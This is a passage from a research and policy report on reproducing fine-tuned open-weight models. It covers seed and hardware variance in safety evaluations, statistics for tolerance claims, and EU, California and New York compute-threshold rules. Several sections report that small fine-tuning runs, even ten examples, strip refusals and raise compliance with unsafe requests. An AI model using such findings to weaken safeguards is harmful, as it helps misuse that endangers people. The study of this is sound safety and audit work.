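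To reproduce a fine-tuned model, an auditor needs good records from the developer, even when the scorer is open-weight. Wu, Yu and Rus (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Development-Tuned Representation Sensitivity for Medical QA Data Selection*, used Google's open-weight MedGemma to choose 128 examples for its own fine-tuning from each of five sets of medical questions. Averaged over three seeds, their method beat random selection from the same shortlist by 1.49 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. Nobody can now repeat the runs exactly, because their code did not fix which revision of MedGemma it downloaded, they had not kept the software versions, and they had requested different types of GPU for different methods. They also couldn't check whether MedGemma had already seen their test questions, because Google trained it on some of the same collections but has not released a list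 of the examples. Access to the pool of candidate examples did help them find and remove four test questions that also appeared in it.

### How far safety results shift between runs

The five retrained models in the invented case agreed fairly well. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well real retrained models agree in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 14,624 examples from versions of either Alpaca or Dolly without safety-related questions. They ran each combination with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes over the data. With a control experiment, this produced 150 saved models. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and an evaluator model judged whether each response gave substantial help.

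Fine-tuning on either dataset made the models substantially more harmful with every seed, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. That is a difference of about 40 requests, though some of it may come from random sampling of the answers. Repeated tests of the same model also gave different results, and these generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models.

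In the control experiment, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. This did much less damage, which suggests that the content of the training data matters more than the mechanics of fine-tuning. An auditor can run the same control if the developer has published the subset.

A closed model was harder to study. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, its harmfulness fell instead of rising. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safeguards during or after fine-tuning, but they couldn't separate the effect of those safeguards from that of the data.

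Other tests show both smaller and larger differences. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with two seeds. The rate of harmful answers never differed by more than 2.3 points between matching runs, but the rate of needless refusals differed by up to 8 points. A model's answers can also vary without retraining. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested one unchanged model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of sampling seed and temperature. For 32% of the prompts, the model refused under some combinations and complied under others.

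### Seeds, hardware and small training sets

Ability scores can vary just as much. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The differences they had attributed to better data or training methods were all smaller than that 7.7-point range, and they abandoned five conclusions. One of those differences was the half-point lead of a subset selected by score over a random subset of the same size. But all three models reliably reasoned in Greek, so some behaviors can be stable across seeds even when ability scores vary.

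Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same model. Besides the rounding differences that make hosted scorers unstable, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists causes in the training software, such as automatic switching between algorithms. It also cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights produced a very different final model.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether repeating a model's training reproduces its safeguards. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model two more times, using the original seed, data and starting weights but their own GPUs. They then gave every model the same safety training and measured how often each one failed to refuse each of 3,212 adversarial prompts. The correlation between these failure rates averaged 0.844 for runs with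 the same seed, only slightly higher than the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. Changing the hardware had no detectable effect of its own, since the two new runs differed from each other almost as much as from the original.

An auditor of a fine-tuned open-weight model usually avoids this problem by downloading the original base model. When Chang and colleagues repeated only the safety training from the same base, the correlation averaged 0.984, so the models failed on nearly the same prompts. Their overall failure rates were less consistent. Across 150 models, the safety-training seed explained 19% of the variance in those rates, the pretraining run 32% and the pretraining data 49%.

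Hardware can also affect the test. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the same weights and prompts can produce different answers on different types of GPU, even at temperature zero. It proposes software that fixes the order and precision of the arithmetic on every GPU. The software is meant partly for finance, healthcare and law, where an auditor may need to replay an exact response.

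It is unclear whether smaller training sets increase the variation between runs. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Tasks with less training data tended to vary more, but the correlation was only −0.25. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) found that a tiny model's variation fell rapidly as the subset grew, though each seed also drew different examples. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.13 to 0.6 points over three runs on just 200 text sequences. The Greek model varied far more, despite having about 59,000 examples.

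The quality of the data may matter as much as the amount. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) corrupted 40% of the labels in a training set for Llama 2. With one random seed the model lost no accuracy, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it collapsed completely.

Rerunning a selection method that involves chance adds another source of variation, which an auditor who has the published subset can avoid. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measures this variation separately from that of training seeds, using random subsets of a web collection. At the smaller of two scales, the standard deviation was 0.26 points across subsets and 0.41 across seeds. At the larger scale, the figures were 0.45 and 0.09, so the choice of subset mattered more than the seed. The total variation can still be small. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search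 for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), three complete repeats of a selection procedure ended within 0.59 points of one another.

### What tolerance a claim needs

Many published figures come from one run. For *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025), for example, researchers trained each model in the main experiments once and used three seeds only for a check on one dataset. An auditor who reruns the training n times, and gets an average of m with a standard deviation of s, can expect the original run to fall within this range 95% of the time:

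m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here t allows for the uncertainty in s, and is 2.78 for five runs and 2.09 for 20. Suppose the five retrained models in the invented case refused 64% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The range is then 55% to 73%. The company's model refused 61%, which is inside the range, so the auditor has reproduced the result within a stated tolerance. The base model's 92% is far outside. With 20 runs and the same mean and standard deviation, the range would narrow to about 58% to 70%.

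A few runs give a poor estimate of how much results vary between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Showing that one training method is better than another takes more runs. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ the true difference, then

runs per method ≈ 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. With the variation measured in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method and a 2-point gain about 100.

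A safety claim often states a minimum, such as "models trained this way refuse at least 90% of these requests". If a share β of runs would miss the minimum, the chance that N runs all meet it is (1 − β)^N. For β = 10% and N = 22, that chance is just under 10%. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) therefore requires 22 runs with no misses, or 59 with at most two, before a developer can claim with 90% confidence that at most 10% of runs would miss the minimum.

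More training runs can't make up for a very small test. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs with identical settings had refusal rates of 20% and 40%, but the test had only ten prompts, so the difference was two responses. A refusal rate of 50% on ten prompts has a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76%. On 200 prompts, the interval would be about 43% to 57%.

Models with similar average accuracy can also give different answers to the same questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average accuracy of Zhou, Savova and Wang's models hardly changed with the seed, yet two models typically disagreed on about 5% of the questions. An auditor interested in one kind of request should therefore compare the responses individually.

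### Attempts to repeat studies of commercial models

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to repeat published software-engineering research. They examined 85 articles from two leading 2024 conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 came with code and data that looked complete, and the team could run only five of those. They repeated each of the five studies 15 to 30 times and checked whether the published figures fell within the 95% range of the new results. They partly reproduced two studies and could not reproduce the other three.

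Some of the gaps between reported and reproduced results were large. One article reported that models translated Python programs into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time, but the 95% range over 15 repeats was 45.6% to 55.3%. The article specified GPT-4 but not which snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues had to guess.

Retired models caused problems in five of the 18 studies, but missing and incomplete files were a bigger problem. Of the 85 articles, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had files too incomplete to use. Half of the articles with a badge for reusable materials no longer met the badge's requirements about a year later. None of this research was about data selection, so the failure rate there may be different. The findings still suggest that replacing proprietary scorers with open-weight ones would solve only part of the problem, because developers also need to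 publish working code and exact versions.

### What the weights reveal about a model's origins

Sometimes an auditor has only the weights, for example when someone uploads a modified model to a hosting site without documentation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes statistical tests for whether two models share an origin, and methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. LoRA can also leave a trace, because subtracting the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned one leaves γBA, which has no more independent columns than B. If the auditor finds only 16 independent columns, apart from rounding errors, the developer probably used LoRA with 16 columns in B, but this reveals nothing about the training examples.

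Comparing two models takes little compute, but tracing the lineage of every model on a site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Most methods also assume that each model has one parent. They can't yet handle merged models, models trained on another model's output, or people who hide where a model came from.

An auditor can also identify a model's base from its behaviour. Chang and colleagues took two safety-trained versions of each of 75 pretrained models and tried to match them by their failure rates on adversarial prompts. They matched all 75 pairs correctly, and 98% of them with only 50 random prompts. Both versions had gone through the same kind of safety training, so the method might not work after different fine-tuning.

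With cryptographic proofs of training, a developer could also prove that it followed a certain procedure, or left out a certain kind of data, without revealing the data. At present, such proofs take too much computation for models with billions of parameters and trillions of training examples. Fine-tuning on a small subset would solve the problem of too many examples, but the model would still have too many parameters. In the invented case, these methods could confirm which base model the company used, but they couldn't show why the scorer had rejected the refusals.

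### Limits on what developers can release

The company in the invented case has a good reason to keep its pool private, because the conversations come from patients. Removing names may not protect someone with a rare illness. The company could instead publish each conversation's score and a label for whether the assistant refused. Outsiders could then discover, without reading the conversations, that the scorer had rejected nearly all the refusals. But they would have to trust the labels, and they couldn't retrain the model. An auditor with confidential access to the pool could check the labels and retrain the model.

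Copyright can prevent a developer from republishing text that it was allowed to train on. Angermeir and colleagues had a similar problem with research code that had no licence. Their software downloads each study's files from the original source and then applies their corrections openly. A developer could publish web addresses and hashes so that auditors can fetch the same texts and check that they are unchanged. This works only while the originals stay online, and one repository that Angermeir and colleagues looked for had already expired.

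A provider's terms may restrict what customers do with a proprietary scorer's ratings, and they can also hinder safety tests. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. Ten test questions about promoting political beliefs almost certainly caused the flag. The researchers couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped the questions.

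Publishing a subset that weakens safeguards could also help people misuse models. Chang and colleagues dealt with a related risk by releasing their models and a verdict for every prompt, but not the models' responses. A developer could similarly publish a description of a risky subset and give the examples only to vetted auditors. Keeping the examples secret does little to protect refusals, since ten examples can be enough to remove them from an open-weight model. Secrecy is more useful when the data teach a dangerous skill that is hard to learn from public sources.

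### The price of repeated audits

Cheaper training makes these repeated runs affordable. At the prices in the earlier cost example, the 22 runs needed to support a claim about a minimum would cost about $180 using the selected 5% of the pool, compared with $3,600 using all of it.

Small teams already work on this scale. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports about 1,094 runs, with five seeds for each condition. Each run included generating the data, fine-tuning a model and testing it. The study took about 518 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards, an average of less than half a GPU-hour per run.

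If small subsets do make results less stable, some of this advantage disappears. The number of runs needed to detect a difference grows with the square of the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the runs. But if training is 20 times cheaper, the standard deviation would have to be about 4.5 times as large to cancel the saving. Zhou, Savova and Wang found only a weak link, which gives little reason to expect such a large increase, although they studied a much smaller model.

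Testing can take more work than training. Sending 200 requests to each of 22 models produces 4,400 responses, which would take a person about 73 hours to read at one minute each. An auditor would probably use a model to judge the responses, then check a sample by hand.

Low prices don't help an auditor who lacks the necessary files. Angermeir and colleagues spent about $590 repeating the five studies that ran, but more money would not have recovered the missing code for the others. Pretraining is also still expensive to repeat. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which pretraining one model with 7 billion parameters took about 15,000 hours on A100 GPUs, or roughly $77,000 at the price used above. If a fault comes from the base model, few auditors could afford to repeat the training that caused it.

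## Which laws reach a cheaply fine-tuned model

Someone who fine-tunes a model rarely takes on a developer's legal duties. The European Union, California and New York all use the amount of training computation to decide which developers their main rules cover, and an ordinary fine-tuning run, with or without data selection, adds far too little to bring someone under those rules. Some other rules have no computation threshold and depend on what a system does or who can use it.

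### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for models on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider must then also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

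The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses

computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original model

The Commission expects a modification of this size to involve a lot of new data and to change the model in ways that regulators and companies building on it need to know about. It also considers a relative threshold fairer than a fixed one, because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation.

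If a fine-tuner can neither find out nor estimate how much computation the original model took to train, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

Fine-tuners who exceed the threshold have to document only their own changes and data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the fine-tuner must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties.

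The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could in principle decide that a much smaller run had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But fine-tuners have little reason to expect this, because the Commission's *General FAQ* says they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", namely when they use more than a third of the original computation.

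Someone who removes a model's refusals and uses it privately for attacks is probably not a provider, since placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. When a customer uses a company's fine-tuning service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the company modified the model. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would favor treating the company as the modifier.

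### How far ordinary fine-tuning falls below the line

For an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the one-third threshold is 10²⁴ operations. The table compares that threshold with the fine-tuning runs in the earlier cost example and with the run that removed refusals using ten examples.

| Fine-tuning run | Operations | How far below the line |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | About 70,000 times |
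| A chosen 5%, including scoring | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | About 430,000 times |
| A random or published 5% | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | About 1.4 million times |
| Ten harmful examples, seen five times | About 10¹⁵ | About a billion times |

Even without data selection, the full run was far below the threshold, so selection doesn't explain the gap. The figures for the pool runs are based on a model with 8 billion parameters. With 70 billion, training on the whole pool would still fall about 8,000 times short. If a fine-tuner doesn't know the original total, the fallback threshold is lower, at 3.3 × 10²², which is still about 2,300 times the full run.

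At the earlier GPU price, a modification of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $11 million. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it imagined an attacker whose budget might reach seven figures. Even that attacker would stay below the threshold for this model.

Data selection could make a legal difference only to very large modifications. Suppose a company plans to train the example model for one epoch on new data, using 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the limit. Training on a selected 40% of the data would take 8 × 10²³ operations, which is below the limit. Scoring the data with a model of the same size would take another 6.7 × 10²³, bringing the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁴, which is above the limit.

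The outcome therefore depends on whether scoring counts. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Running a scorer doesn't update them, so the company would stay below the threshold. For models with systemic risk, the Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, which probably includes running a scorer over the pool. Training a separate scorer may not count, because the Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models such as reward models.

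### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

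New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models derived from a frontier model by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. The amended version drops the dollar figure and distillation and copies California's definition almost word for word, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

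The law no longer includes a dollar figure, so a model doesn't fall out of its scope when computing gets cheaper. But the law also no longer covers distillation, so a developer can train a smaller model on a frontier model's output and stay outside the law, provided the smaller model remains below 10²⁶ operations.

It is unclear whether a fine-tuner inherits the original developer's compute total. The New York definition in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* counts the original run and later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that anyone who fine-tunes a model above the threshold has trained a frontier model, even if the run took only minutes. It could also mean that the total covers only one developer's own work, so a fine-tuner would have to use more than 10²⁶ operations alone to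 meet the definition.

Data selection doesn't change whether the two laws apply on either reading. Suppose the original model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the fine-tuner inherits that total, a run of any size crosses the threshold. If not, the ordinary run of 1.44 × 10¹⁹ operations is about seven million times too small, and selecting 5% of the data makes it smaller still. The model in the EU example stays outside both laws on either reading, because its original training and fine-tuning together come to about 3% of the threshold.

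A small fine-tuner would probably escape the heaviest duties even if it inherited the original model's computation total. In California, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, update it annually, report their catastrophic risk assessments to the state and protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York now uses revenue instead of computation to decide who counts as a large frontier developer.

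### Rules that depend on use

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026. The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes, none of which affects the one-third test. But two new bans could apply to people who fine-tune image models, however much computation they use. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material.

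A company or person may not place on the market a system intended to make these images. The ban also covers general systems that lack adequate safeguards, if their design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". People also may not use any system to make this material.

The bans address the clearest known harm from fine-tuned open-weight models, but they cover AI systems, so it is uncertain how they apply to someone who uploads only weights, with no software to run them. The article also gives no figure for how much modification is significant. If a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning is insignificant, a developer whose image model can generate abusive images after such a run may have to add stronger safeguards. In that case, cheaper fine-tuning could increase the original developer's duties.

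The Act's rules for high-risk systems also depend on use. They cover certain regulated products and eight areas of use, including border control and the administration of justice. Someone who turns another company's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, even without training it. Under the amendment, these rules apply from December 2027 for the eight areas and from August 2028 for the products.

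The original provider must help the new one by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

### What developers must document about selection

The most detailed duty is in Annex XI of the AI Act, which lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, the list includes the type and origin of the training data, how it was cleaned and filtered, the number of data points, and "how the data was obtained and selected". A provider that uses a scorer must therefore describe its selection method.

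A separate California law, summarised in the text of SB 53 (the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*), requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data before offering a system to Californians. The duty also applies to a "substantial modification", so it may reach some fine-tuners. The summary mentions no compute threshold.

| Duty | Who sees the information | What it covers | Scorer's version or rejected examples |
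|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Regulators, on request | Data, filtering and selection method | Not specified |
| EU information for companies building on the model | Those companies | Type and origin of data, curation methods | Not specified |
| EU public summary | Everyone | Content used for training | Not specified |
| EU access to data for high-risk systems | Regulators | Training, validation and test data | Not specified |
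| California's training-data law | Everyone | Data used for training | Not specified in the summary |

A developer could probably satisfy the EU's technical requirement by reporting that it had used a commercial model to rate 60,000 conversations and kept the best 3,000. The annex doesn't mention the items disclosed at the higher levels in the previous section, such as the prompt, the snapshot, the scores and the rejected conversations.

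The company in the invented medical case might not have to provide even the short description, because its fine-tuning run would be far below the one-third threshold. If its assistant counted as high-risk, regulators could demand full access to the training data, including the 3,000 selected conversations. The company could argue that the 57,000 rejected conversations were never training data.

The Commission counts the computation used to generate discarded data. If a developer with a systemic-risk model generates 100 private training examples and keeps ten, it has to count the operations used to generate all 100, but it apparently doesn't have to describe the 90 it discarded. Developers could easily record the scorer's exact version and the number of rejected examples of each kind, but they would have to do it during selection, since a company may retire the scorer before a regulator asks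 about it.

A provider is also exempt from writing the technical documentation if it releases a model without systemic risk under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content because, as the European Commission acknowledges, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data. So for many open-weight models, no EU rule on general-purpose models requires the provider to describe its data selection method.

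### Compute thresholds and their alternatives

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can check for themselves whether a model meets it. Training computation combines the size of a model and the amount of data into one number, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The Commission accepts any estimation method that is accurate to within 30%. It considered listing the capabilities of a general-purpose model instead, but found this infeasible because such models have so many uses.

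A high threshold also limits the number of people who have to comply. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ operations and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A rule for everyone who fine-tunes a model would cover students, hobbyists and small companies, most of whom do nothing dangerous.

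Compute is a poor measure of how fine-tuning affects a model's safeguards. Equally large subsets of harmless training data can weaken safeguards to very different degrees, and no compute threshold can distinguish between them. A threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning that removes refusals would also cover nearly every other fine-tuning run.

Better data selection also weakens a fixed threshold over time. If a chosen 5% of the data worked as well as all of it, a run just below the threshold could achieve as much as a run 20 times larger on the full data. The evidence on selection suggests a smaller effect, but other improvements in training also weaken the threshold. The Commission can adjust the Act's thresholds for systemic risk, and it says its approach to modified models may change too.

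A capability test would measure the danger more directly than a compute threshold. The AI Act already allows for one, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The criteria include benchmark results, the tools the model can use, the quality or size of its data, and its number of users.

Such tests are expensive and hard to standardise. A fine-tuner who spent $8 on training could easily spend more on testing. The Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first, and models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds can give noticeably different safety results. The legal standard also changes over time, because "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the best models improve, an older one could fall below the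 standard without becoming any less dangerous.

A rule about use does not require testing every model. It can apply to someone who removed refusals with ten examples as easily as to someone who spent $11 million, and it places no burden on the majority, who do no harm. It is hard to enforce because investigators have to find the person responsible, usually after the harm has occurred, and people can upload modified weights anonymously or never share them.

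Rules about use seem to suit fine-tuners better, because it is hard to tell a run's purpose from its cost or computation. Compute thresholds suit the original developers better, because they know how much computation they used, and those above the threshold can usually afford to test their models. California's lawmakers accepted that this leaves a gap. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) state that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

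### Duties of original developers

Most fine-tuners have no duty to test their models, so much depends on whether the original developer tests for what others might do to its model. Under the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life. The European Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change those risks. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications, such as a cheap fine-tuning run that removes refusals.

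A provider could meet that responsibility with a fine-tuning test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. The guidelines don't prescribe such a test and leave specific measures to a code of practice. Annex XI requires providers of systemic-risk models to describe, where applicable, their adversarial testing and any adaptations of the model, including fine-tuning. A model with safeguards stays in the systemic-risk category, because the Commission treats safeguards as ways to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

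The model in the worked example took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold. Unless the Commission designates it, none of these safety duties applies, so neither its developer nor an ordinary fine-tuner has to test it for systemic risk. If the developer releases it under a free licence, the developer doesn't have to produce technical documentation either. Providers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

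Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for providers by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

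### Hosting platforms

A site that only hosts models takes on none of these developer duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer uploads its general-purpose model to another organisation's repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's owner. New York similarly defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, which a host has not done.

Hosts can still choose to remove a model, but they can't remove copies stored elsewhere. The Commission can ask a provider to recall a model from the market, but this is practical only if the weights have stayed on the provider's own servers. Someone who uploads a small modification of another developer's model normally isn't a provider under the one-third test, so the Commission may be able to ask only the original developer.
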